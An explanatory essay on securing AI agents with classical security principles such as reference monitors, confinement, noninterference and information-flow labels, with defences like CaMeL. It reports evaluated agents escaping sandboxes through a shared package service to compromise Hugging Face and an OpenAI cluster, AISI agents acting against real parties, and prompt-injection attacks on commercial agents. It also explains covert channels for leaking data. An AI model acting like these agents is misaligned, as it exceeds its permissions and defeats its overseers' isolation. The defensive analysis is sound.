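An employer vets a candidate by checking their record and references before granting access. Testing a model before deployment is similar, and in some ways more thorough, since a company can put a model through thousands of invented situations. But the results describe only one version under the conditions of the test, so a company that replaces the model should vet again. A model that behaves differently in tests could also pass all of them, whereas a candidate can't easily fake twenty years of honest work.

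**Separation of duties.** Many companies have one employee enter a new supplier and another approve the first payment, so a fraud needs two dishonest people. Two copies of a model provide much less protection because they have the same weaknesses, and a planted instruction that steers one may steer the other. Nadella says no model should be solely responsible for verifying its own work, and he wants companies to use a variety of models. He also warns that one opaque model watching another can leave a company with "nested black boxes". Different models may not be enough either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers got past both a model and its guard by preparing an attack for each. A clerk or a simple program that compares account numbers is a more independent second party.

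**Auditing** carries over best. A harness can record everything an agent reads and every action it requests, which no employer could do with a person. The record has to come from outside the model, and Nadella asks for evidence that lets a company reproduce an outcome without relying on the model's own account. The Replit case supports this. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he did later, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion. But an audit comes after the event, so it can't retrieve data that has already left the company.

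The risk of losing a job and a career, or of going to prison, can deter an employee from stealing. A model has no salary or career to lose. The company can withdraw or retrain it, but there is little reason to think that this prospect deters a model as the prospect of dismissal deters an employee. Writing a threat into the prompt would only add another instruction that the model might not follow. The law can still deter the people involved, including an outsider who plants an instruction and a firm that deploys an agent carelessly.

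The loss of deterrence affects how much access an agent should have. A company that lets a clerk approve $10,000 relies partly on the clerk's honesty and partly on the clerk knowing that theft would probably end in court. The threat of court doesn't deter an agent doing the same job, and the agent may make thousands of decisions in the time a clerk makes one. Copying the clerk's permissions would therefore give the agent more freedom than the company meant to give the clerk.

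### "Not relied on" and "hostile"

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the strictest position, that a security argument should assume nothing about the model's behaviour or its resistance to manipulation. The paper neither claims that models have bad aims nor rules it out. Good behaviour can help the other defences, but security must not depend on it alone, and the argument should still hold if the company switches models.

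This lets the company prevent a failure without first diagnosing its cause. The bank can refuse a payment to an unapproved account without anyone knowing whether the model misread a digit or was stealing. The company also doesn't have to guess which kind of failure the next model will be prone to.

One objection is that this treats an assistant as an enemy, and people who regard a tool as an enemy may use it badly or not at all. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some agents may turn against the organisations using them, but it also advised companies to treat AI as "a teammate, not a threat". The other objection is that every restriction that stops a bad action may also stop a useful one.

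The first objection confuses "untrusted" with "hostile", which is a prediction about what the model will do. "Untrusted" means only that the security argument does not depend on the model behaving well. An operating system keeps a calculator program out of other programs' memory, which does not imply that the calculator is malicious. Similarly, many firms require a second signature on large cheques even when the treasurer is honest.

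The two views also lead to different decisions. A company that does not rely on its model to enforce the $200 limit can still use the model's opinion on whether an invoice matches an order, but a company that thought its model was hostile would have no use for that opinion.

The company still has to rely on the model's opinion of whether an invoice matches an order, so anyone who uses a model has to assume something about it. The company trusts the model to match invoices with orders but not to stay within the spending limits, which determine how much a bad match can cost. If the company also restricted payments to a list of approved accounts, the $6,000 that the agent could spend on a task would at worst go to suppliers the company already deals with, and the company could probably get much of it back.

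The objection about usefulness is harder to answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that outside controls require engineering effort, reduce speed, and can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. An agent may need to follow a stranger's documentation, or send a confidential figure to someone entitled to it, and a cautious rule would block both.

The right permissions also change with the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on a problem report and then to summarise it. The second task needs different permissions, but the agent's input still contains untrusted text from the first. Clearing the input would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

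How hard it is to restrict a model depends heavily on the job. A list of approved suppliers is easy to maintain and rarely gets in the way of honest work. An agent that does open-ended research has to read unfamiliar sites and run code that nobody has seen before, so it is much harder to write rules that block harmful actions and allow useful ones. If a company can't write such rules and can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

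## Checks placed outside the model

If a company doesn't rely on its model to keep to a limit, something outside the model has to enforce it. Security engineers have had a design for this since 1972, when James P. Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson assumed that some of them might write programs to attack it. The design therefore had to enforce limits on access whatever those programs did.

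### The reference monitor

In Anderson's design, a program can't open a file or use a device directly. It makes a request, and a reference monitor compares the request with a record of what that user may do before anything happens. Anderson set three requirements for any working version:

- it must be tamper-proof;
- the system must always invoke it;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

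The coding agent Amp could edit its own list of permitted commands, so that check was not tamper-proof. A payment check in the harness fails the second requirement if a script can reach the bank without it. The size requirement supports the other two, because nobody knows whether a program can alter or bypass the mechanism unless somebody can examine all of it.

A language model can't meet the size requirement, which is a problem for companies that want a second model to approve the first one's actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that such a model has no precise specification of which actions it will permit after which histories, so nobody can prove that it applies the intended policy. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest correcting a model's judgement with deterministic information from outside it. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history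 and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. The invoice company could use its order records in the same way, blocking any payment that has no matching order even if both models approve the invoice.

Ordinary software often has trouble meeting the size requirement too. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for the commands and scripts that agents run. The sandbox has about 7,000 lines of code, which a patient reviewer could read. But its trusted computing base also includes the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, and Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of the threats they address. Most companies will have to accept a similarly large base, since few can replace the operating system.

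### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles. Four of them matter most for agents.

Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the fewest permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this partly because it limits the damage from accidents, so the principle was not meant only to stop attackers. The invoice agent has to read invoices and request payments, but it doesn't need to edit the list of suppliers, and without that permission it can't corrupt the list by misreading something.

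Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every protected object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. If the company drops a supplier at noon, a harness that saved its morning approval of the supplier would still pay it in the afternoon. The principle also requires reliably identifying who is making each request, which is difficult when agents start helpers of their own.

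With fail-safe defaults, the system refuses a request unless a rule allows it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a company forgets to put a supplier on its approved list, the supplier will soon call about an unpaid invoice. If the company instead keeps a list of banned accounts and forgets one, a payment to that account goes through and perhaps nobody notices. Sandlock applies the same principle to itself. It denies an operation when it can't reliably enforce a rule, and it refuses to start on a version of Linux too old to support its rules.

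Under the principle of least common mechanism, designers should minimise what different users share and depend on, because anything shared may carry information from one user to another (sometimes as a covert channel). For example, an accounting firm might run one invoice agent for each of two competing clients. If both agents use the same temporary folder, one client's agent could see the other client's prices, even though each agent has permission to use the folder.

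### One payment request

Suppose the invoice company puts a monitor between the agent and the bank, on a machine that the agent can reach only by sending requests. The company keeps its list of approved suppliers there too. The agent reads an invoice and sends a request to pay $180 to supplier 4417.

1. The monitor reads the supplier number and the amount. If either is missing or malformed, it refuses.
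2. It works out which agent and which task the request belongs to from the connection that carried it. It ignores anything the model wrote about its own identity.
3. It checks that this task may make payments and that the agent has taken fewer than 30 actions. The count is accurate only if the agent's other actions also pass through the monitor.
4. It finds supplier 4417 on the approved list and takes the bank account number from there.
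5. It compares $180 with the $200 limit.
6. It sends the payment to the bank, using a credential that the model has never seen, and records the payment where the agent can't edit the record.
7. It tells the agent that the payment succeeded. If the bank's reply also contained the company's balance, the monitor leaves that out.

If the model had asked for $2,000, the request would have stopped at the fifth step. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count a blocked request as a security violation. Whatever the model requests, the policy holds as long as the monitor blocks every request the policy forbids.

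Programmers have often mishandled the gap between the fifth and sixth steps. If the monitor checks an amount in a shared file and then tells the bank to read the same file, something could change the amount in between. Wang and Zheng faced this problem in Sandlock, where one part of a program can change a network address while the sandbox is checking it. Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself. The invoice monitor should likewise send the bank the figures it checked.

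The monitor also has to be placed where it can observe enough. An operating system can detect that a program is connecting to the bank, but it usually can't determine how much money a message sent over that connection would move. The payment monitor can read the amount but won't detect a script that opens its own connection. The company can combine them by having the operating system block every route to the bank except the one through the payment monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts a reference monitor spread over several places like this, provided that together they check every relevant action and nothing can bypass them.

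Sandlock divides its work in a similar way. The kernel enforces rules that don't depend on what the program does later, such as which folders it may read. A small supervising program handles decisions that depend on the details of a request. Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about five milliseconds to startup, and on their machine it was 44 times faster from start to finish than Docker, a common way of isolating programs. Speed matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and developers tend to switch off protection that makes them wait.

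Sandlock's memory limit is an example of a check that covers only some requests. The supervisor adds up the memory a program asks for, but the program's memory can also grow without going through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng consider the limit sufficient for code that is merely buggy, and recommend the kernel's own limits for code meant to exhaust the machine.

It is hard to find a useful place to apply rules to an agent that uses a web browser. The agent acts by clicking and typing, but a rule about clicks is nearly useless because the same click can open a help page or approve a loan. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, the action has to leave the browser as one of these messages, which show much more clearly than the click what the agent is asking the site to do.

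### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the classical principles to explain attacks on commercial agents. In its threat model, the attacker controls some of what an agent reads, such as a web page, a document or tool output, but has no access to the model's internals and has not already broken into the trusted computing base. An authorised person sets the policy, and outside material can't expand it.

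The paper uses five principles. Least privilege and complete mediation come from the 1975 list, and tamper resistance for the trusted computing base was one of Anderson's requirements. Secure information flow covers what happens to information after a program has legitimately obtained it. The fifth principle, "human weak link", is that designers should allow for users who approve things they don't understand, administrators who set policies too loosely, and developers who make mistakes in the monitor.

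The paper then marks which principles each of the eleven attacks broke. Most broke two, and a couple broke three.

| Principle | Attacks that broke it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 of 11 | A ChatGPT app sent a user's conversations to an outsider's server |
| Least privilege | 6 of 11 | A tool for sharing test pages could expose all the files of Devin, a coding agent |
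| Complete mediation | 3 of 11 | Material passed through DeepSeek's platform without an adequate check |
| Tamper resistance | 2 of 11 | Amp could edit its own permissions |
| Human weak link | 2 of 11 | An agent operating a computer fell for a trick adapted from scams on people |

In the ChatGPT case, the boundary around the app's stored memories failed. The app treated these memories as a record of the user's preferences, but text from an outside document could get into them, so one poisoned document could affect every later conversation. The app could also contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. Blocking either the memory write or the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft, without requiring a model better at recognising tricks.

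Claude Code's failure was narrower. Anthropic required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but let one such command run without approval. The paper classifies this as a breach of least privilege and secure information flow. It could just as well have called this a breach of complete mediation, since one route out of the sandbox had no effective check.

The marks are judgements, so the counts are only a rough guide. The paper's text differs slightly from its table. The text adds least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for an attack on the code editor Cursor. Counting those would raise the totals to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tamper resistance.

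The breadth of the principle and the narrow sample of cases explain the perfect score for information flow. The paper applies the principle both to secrets that leave the system and to untrusted text that influences the system, and a prompt injection always involves the second. Ten of the eleven cases come from a single security blog, Embrace The Red, which is among the paper's listed affiliations. Researchers often show that a flaw is serious by extracting private data, so a collection of such demonstrations will contain many information leaks.

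A review of past attacks like this one can show that familiar principles describe the failures and that a check in a particular place would have interrupted them. Readers can judge each case for themselves. The review can't show how often agents fail for these reasons, because it includes no agents that broke the principles without being attacked and none that followed them and failed anyway. Nobody rebuilt the eleven products with the proposed defences and attacked them again. The paper acknowledges that some of those defences don't exist yet. It describes its proposed protection for Microsoft's Copilot as incomplete, and the mechanism needed against the attack on ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent, as an open problem.

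### The shared service at OpenAI

All eleven attacks came from outside attackers, but the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face did not. It therefore tests whether the same principles apply when the agent itself finds the weak point.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. In a notice on 24 July, Australia's signals intelligence agency identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype (ASD, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the incident that week. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated its disclosure on 29 July to say that the agents had compromised four services in all.

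The evaluation runs were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the open internet. Each had its own sandbox, and OpenAI had restricted the sandboxes' direct connections. But the runs shared a service that supplied software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this service let the agents get around the network limits and communicate between runs. The agents then compromised Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

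According to the paper, three security principles were broken. Complete mediation failed because OpenAI checked direct connections but not the requests that the package service made on an agent's behalf. Secure information flow failed because information moved between runs that were meant to be separate. Least privilege failed because an agent that needed only to fetch packages could use the service to reach much more of the internet.

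The principle of least common mechanism probably describes the fault best, though it isn't one of the paper's five. The sandboxes were separate but all depended on one shared service. That service had become part of the trusted computing base, because the isolation failed if the service did the wrong thing. It was a general-purpose program built to deliver packages, far from the small, fully tested mechanism Anderson had in mind.

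The invoice company could make the same error without running any dangerous tests. Its agent is allowed to contact only the accounting system and the bank. But if the accounting system can email a document to any address on request, the agent can send documents to anyone without breaking the network rule. Every audit would show the rule as correctly configured. To find the problem, an engineer would have to check what each permitted service can be asked to do.

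OpenAI has since stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported in October that they now train with a stored copy of the web. A model can read a stored page but can't send a message through it to the original site. This is easier to defend than a filter on live traffic, but the stored copy is out of date and doesn't respond. Security experts interviewed by Alspach thought that tests of the most capable models might need environments with no outside connection.

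### CaMeL

A monitor that checks one action at a time can check whether a payment is permitted, but not whether the model requested it because of the company's instructions or a line in an invoice. Better isolation doesn't remove this weakness. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with it by having the model choose the steps before it reads any outside text.

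If the invoice agent used CaMeL, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model sees the company's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the supplier number and the amount, find the matching order, and pay if the two agree.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires somebody to read the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only hand back the values that the program asked for.
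4. The interpreter keeps a note of where each value came from and who may see it.
5. Before any tool runs, the interpreter compares the values and their origins with the policy, and stops if the policy forbids the call.

A planted sentence in the invoice could still cause the second model to return a false amount. The interpreter tracks that the amount came from the invoice, so a policy could block the payment unless the company's own order showed the same amount. The planted sentence could not add a step to the program, because the program is already written and the second model cannot change it. An instruction to email the customer list would have no effect, since no line of the program sends email.

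This design does not require the first model to be a good judge of what is safe. The model writes the plan, and the interpreter controls what the plan may do. The model may still misunderstand the request and write a bad plan, in which case the policy is the only protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and bank transfers while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. They first reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with provable security, then raised the figure to 77% in a revised version of the paper. An agent without the defence completed 84%, so the protected agent completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

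That seems a reasonable tradeoff for paying invoices. However, "provable" applies only to what the interpreter enforces, and assumes that the interpreter has no relevant bugs. The proof doesn't establish that the policy is right.

The benchmark result also may not hold for every kind of work. Christodorescu and colleagues note that designs like CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with clear meanings, such as "pay supplier". An agent that clicks on a screen doesn't have such tools. Planning ahead is also harder when the right steps depend on what the agent finds, as when one problem report turns out to depend on another.

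*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that when a model combines several sources, a system that tracks the origins of data currently has to assume that the answer depends on all of them. After a few such steps, nearly everything carries every origin label, and the labels no longer help separate safe values from unsafe ones. The system can ask a person to approve exceptions, but people tire of being asked. The paper cites later work from 2026 in which the agent considers the labels as it plans, so it completes its tasks with fewer approvals.

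Operating-system tools can provide some of the same separation. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock lets developers split a job into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads untrusted material has no network access, and the stage with network access receives only what the developer chooses to pass along. The kernel enforces the split regardless of the model's output. Sandlock has no interpreter to track individual values, so the developer has to be careful about what passes between stages.

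### New rules for testing in Britain and Australia

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month that OpenAI's became public. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation that ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

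The AISI sandbox held throughout. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents used it for something else. Unlike at OpenAI, where a shared service undermined a strict rule, the system at AISI enforced a rule that allowed too much. Even a flawless reference monitor would have let the agents through, because it only applies the policy it is given.

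AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered permissions applies here over a longer period, since the permission stayed the same while the agents using it changed.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI has made the changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and can now resume most evaluations.

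One of the changes, made in 2026, was that staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which dates from 1975. AISI certainly knew the principle and already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but it had made an exception for cyber tests because realistic attackers have internet access.

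AISI also introduced monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can block an action. Its general security monitoring had not raised the alarm until 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, so most of the delay was in noticing the behaviour. Monitoring that can only send an alert is a form of audit. Once it can stop an action before it takes effect, it starts to act as a reference monitor, and it then matters whether every action passes through it.

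AISI also changed the tests themselves. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI now checks that each task can be solved as intended, which gives agents less reason to look for another way. But agents also went beyond their task in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so AISI wants designers to assume that a capable model may do this and to limit in advance what it can do.

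Australia published more general advice on 12 November. *Securing AI testing environments* is for organisations that test agents with access to code, credentials or networks, or with the model's safeguards reduced. It warns them against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke, which extends least privilege to how long an agent keeps its access.

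The Australian document doesn't cover agents in everyday use, so the invoice company would need other guidance. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand had issued joint guidance on 1 May for organisations that build or operate agents. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the Australian agency has also concluded that nobody can fix prompt injection within AI systems and urges controls in the harness.

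### Lessons that transfer unchanged

Anderson's requirements apply regardless of how the program under control works or what it is trying to do. A monitor that an agent can edit, or a check that covers only some of the routes to the bank, is useless whether the agent runs on a language model or on code that a criminal wrote by hand. Tamper resistance, complete mediation, fail-safe defaults and least common mechanism therefore apply unchanged to AI agents. The package service at OpenAI would have been a hole in the isolation for any program that could find it.

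Engineers can still aim for least privilege with AI agents, but they can't always apply it as they would to ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its required permissions once, before anybody installs it. For an agent whose tasks keep changing, a person or a program has to work out that list again for each task.

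## Confinement and covert channels

Permissions control what an agent can access, but not what happens to information after the agent has read it. The invoice agent has to read the prices in the company's orders and write to suppliers. If a monitor allows both and checks nothing else, one supplier's price can end up in a message to a competing supplier.

Confinement means keeping a program from passing information to anyone not authorised to have it. Butler Lampson named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973).

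### The customer and the service

In the note, a customer runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls the service. For example, a small firm might use a program that calculates taxes and have to give it the firm's accounts.

Even if the service can access only the data it was given, it can harm the customer in two ways. It may do the calculation badly, in which case the customer has the wrong figures as evidence and can ask for compensation. Or it may send a copy of the accounts to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work other than certifying the program, but had some hope of blocking leaks.

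Here the client needs protection from an untrusted service. So security engineers have considered arrangements other than the web-shop rule, under which the server distrusts the client. The invoice company is in much the same position as Lampson's customer, because it gives its data to a model that somebody else built.

Every leak in the note goes to the service's owner. A model might leak to its provider, but also to a supplier who planted an instruction in an invoice or to a stranger whose help it sought, so the company can't protect itself by watching a single recipient.

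Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program. A confined program must be unable to leak information, but it doesn't have to keep working, and one that misbehaves may get stuck. To call a model untrusted is to take the same attitude toward it.

### Files, bills and the load on the machine

The note lists several ways for a service to get data to its owner and sorts them into three kinds of channel.

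| Kind of channel | Example in the 1973 note | Possible counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the owner can read | A note in a folder that another client's agent can open |
| Legitimate | The bill for the service | The amount of a payment, which the supplier sees |
| Covert | The load on the machine | The time the agent takes to answer a supplier |

Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Whether the file is in use is then stored information that one program can set and another can detect, so it can serve as a storage channel. An operating system can close this channel by giving the confined program its own copy of the file, so that no other program can tell when the confined program is reading. Lampson thought most storage channels were fairly easy to close in this way once somebody had noticed them.

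The bill is harder to deal with because the service's owner is entitled to see it. A dishonest service could choose an amount that encodes something about the customer. Lampson estimated that a bill in a restricted format could still carry a few bits, or a few tens of bits.

Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". A program that computes heavily or makes the machine move a lot of data in and out of memory affects how fast everything else runs, and another program can observe the change. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow. But information theory provides ways to send a message reliably through noise, so a small effect on the machine's speed is enough if the sender has time. (American government criteria later used "covert channel" more broadly, for hidden uses of storage as well as of timing.)

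### Total isolation and cheaper rules

Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Otherwise it could store one customer's data and hand it over when its owner next called the program. A language model's weights don't normally change while people use it, but many harnesses save notes for later tasks. The invoice company could delete those notes after every task, but the agent would then have to rediscover each month that a certain supplier puts the order number in an odd place.

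Given that, total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, is enough to guarantee confinement. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information, and a program affects the load on the machine without making any deliberate request.

The more usable rule is transitivity. If a confined program calls another program, the second must be trusted or confined as well. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it. "Trusted" here means that the program will neither leak the data itself nor help a confined program leak it.

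Many tools that aren't malicious would fail this test, such as the accounting system that emails documents to any address on request. Transitivity would require the company to remove that function or confine the accounting system too. The rule also applies to any helper the agent starts. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the shared package service was neither confined nor trustworthy in this sense.

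The note proposes a rule called masking for the legitimate and covert channels, under which the customer determines everything the service puts into them. Customers would therefore write their own bills. Lampson pointed out that businesses already do something similar with purchase orders, where the buyer works out the price from published terms and the seller can refuse the order. The payment monitor could do the same by taking the amount from the company's own order and ignoring any amount the model wrote.

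Masking a covert channel takes more work, because the operating system has to make the program's visible effects match what the customer specified. It may have to slow the program down or use the disk unnecessarily. The overhead may be high, so Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information the channel can carry.

All these rules depend on somebody having found the channels. Lampson writes that their number is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples were the full range he could think of, and he treated the list as complete only for the sake of a plausibility argument. An engineer who closes every channel on the list may therefore leave others open.

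### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition that doesn't require a list of channels. The research institute SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, calls one security domain noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs the other later sees.

For a simple program, let *p* be the public input, *s* the secret input, and *f(p, s)* the output that an outsider can see. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every public input *p* and every pair of secrets *s₁* and *s₂*,

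*f(p, s₁) = f(p, s₂).*

The outsider sees the same thing whatever the secret is, and so learns nothing about it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so for a model, the probability distribution over what the outsider sees would have to be the same whatever the secret is.

Suppose the accounting firm with two competing clients used a single agent for both. When the second client asks about its own invoices, the probability of each possible answer must not depend on what the first client's invoices contain. This condition is much stronger than forbidding the agent to quote the first client's invoices. An agent that became slightly more cautious about a supplier because of something in the first client's files would violate it.

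Many useful programs can't satisfy the definition. A login page has to respond differently to a right and a wrong password, and the difference reveals something about the correct password. An office that publishes the total of its confidential salaries also reveals something about each salary.

Shared hardware makes noninterference harder to achieve because programs on one machine compete for the processor, memory and disk. If the first client's job is large, the second client's answer may arrive later, even if its text is the same. The second client can see that delay, so noninterference fails. Separate machines would remove most of this interference, but they cost more, and AI providers commonly run many customers' requests on the same hardware. A mathematically correct proof of noninterference can still leave out timing if *f* stands only for the text of the answer.

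### Counting the bits in an answer

If some leakage is unavoidable, a company can still calculate the most information an output could leak. An agent that must choose one of *N* fixed replies conveys at most log₂ *N* bits each time. With 16 possible replies, the limit is 4 bits per reply, so 1,000 replies sent can carry at most 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters of ordinary text. The limit per reply holds however capable the model is, because it depends only on the number of distinguishable replies.

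Whether 4,000 bits is a small amount depends on the secret. It could hold only about a paragraph of a long contract. But a 16-digit card number contains fewer than 54 bits, so 14 replies could convey one, and 1,000 replies could convey 75. A company that keeps card numbers away from the agent can tolerate many more bits per reply than one that doesn't.

The calculation also assumes that the recipient sees only the content of the replies. If the recipient can tell a fast reply from a slow one, each reply can carry one more bit, and the limit for 1,000 replies rises to 5,000 bits. Sending every reply after the same delay would remove the extra bit.

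Masking limits how much information the agent can leak through a payment. A payment of up to $200, counted in cents, can take 20,000 values, so the amount can carry just over 14 bits to the supplier. If the monitor takes the amount from the company's order, the agent can only decide whether to pay, which carries one bit, provided that it can't also choose when to pay.

A free-text answer of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, has room for 16,000 bits, which is four times the limit for the 1,000 fixed replies. That is still a limit, but it is too high to protect anything. The company can't solve this by shortening the answer to a code, because the user wants the text itself, such as a summary of a contract.

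The recipient of the text therefore matters a good deal. A clerk who may read all the orders can safely receive a free-text summary of them, as long as the summary goes nowhere else. A supplier may see only its own orders, so the company could let the agent send suppliers only a few fixed messages, such as "received", "paid" and "a member of staff will contact you".

### Labels that travel with the data

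When an agent has to write freely to outsiders, a company needs to know what information went into each message. The usual approach is information-flow control, which goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The paper also led to automatic ways of checking that a program handles information securely.

The system attaches a label to each piece of data, computes a label for anything derived from it, and checks that label before releasing the result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may read the data or, in the simplest version, whether it is public or secret. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind, so a result made from secret and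 public data is secret, and one made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

Suppose the invoice agent writes to supplier A about a late delivery:

1. The company's letter template has a label that lets anyone read it, and it is trusted.
2. Supplier A's quotation may go to the company's staff and to A. It came from outside, so it is untrusted.
3. Supplier B's quotation may go to the staff and to B, and is untrusted too.
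4. The model has all three in its input when it writes the letter. Only the staff may read all three, so only the staff may read the letter.
5. The monitor refuses to send the letter to A.

Even if the letter contains no words from B's quotation, the system has to assume that the quotation affected it. In ordinary code, an engineer can often see that one value was calculated from two others and not from a third, but nobody can do this reliably yet with a language model. The resulting accumulation of labels also limits designs like CaMeL.

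*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, gives its isolated model's output the combined labels of everything the model read. An attacker therefore can't pass a planted sentence through the model and get back a value that the system treats as trusted. SPA also labels decisions. If an untrusted email determines whether a payment happens, the payment counts as untrusted even when the amount and account number came from the company's own records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that an agent can become unsafe through what influences it, even if no forbidden content appears.

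One remedy is to keep material out of the model's input until the model needs it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which stores a tool's result in a variable when showing it to the planning model would make the conversation's label stricter. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the model needs information from the contents, FIDES can obtain an answer in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer to "Is this invoice overdue?" carries at most one bit from the invoice to the planner, which leaves very little room for a planted instruction, though the answer could still be false.

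Another remedy is finer labelling. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that an agent reading the web could label each passage by the site it came from. But these labels don't show which passages affected the output, so the paper also proposes research on measuring influence. A system's labels might record how much an output depends on each source, or researchers might trace the influence inside the model. They could also remove or change one input and see whether the agent's actions change.

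Removing an input tests for noninterference experimentally. If the company deletes B's quotation, runs the agent many times and still gets the same range of letters to A, B's quotation probably had little effect. The experiment is weaker than a proof because noninterference must hold for every possible secret, not just the ones somebody tried. A model that mentioned B's price only when it was below a certain figure could pass if every price tested was above that figure.

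### Declassification and endorsement

Strict labels would block a lot of legitimate work, so most systems allow controlled exceptions. Declassification releases specific confidential information to someone who couldn't otherwise receive it. Endorsement lets the system treat specific untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The company might declassify the letter to supplier A after checking that it contains nothing from B, or endorse a supplier's new account number after a clerk has phoned the supplier.

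An exception needs limits, or attackers will target it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines such limits in a small formal language for describing agents. Endorsing a value marks it as trusted but doesn't make it public, so an endorsed password stays secret. Endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data determined whether it would happen, so an invoice can't trigger its own approval, even if it leads the agent to run the approval command.

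Someone or something still has to decide what to release. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), every private record starts with a restrictive label, and ordinary code intercepts each outgoing call and classifies its destination. If confidential records might reach a recipient that the system can't classify, a separate call to a language model compares the proposed message with all the relevant records. Access to the records helps this checker recognise paraphrases, which a filter given only the message would have trouble doing.

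This arrangement guarantees that the check happens, but a model makes the decision and can be wrong. The checker doesn't receive the agent's wider conversation, which protects it from much of what the agent has read. It does receive the records and the message, and either could contain planted text. The design is therefore stronger than asking the agent to check itself, but weaker than a rule that no private record may ever leave.

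Digital signatures can help with endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature on a tool's documentation might justify a less restrictive label. A signature shows who wrote the documentation, but the author may have made a mistake. The paper therefore recommends that the policy authorise any relaxation of the label and that the monitor keep checking what the agent does afterwards.

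When output goes only to the user, *SPA* can remove the parts the user may not see and display the rest, rather than refuse the whole output. It can do this because displaying text doesn't by itself act on anything outside. Sending a redacted email to a supplier would be riskier, since the agent can't take it back.

### Two and a half hours in September

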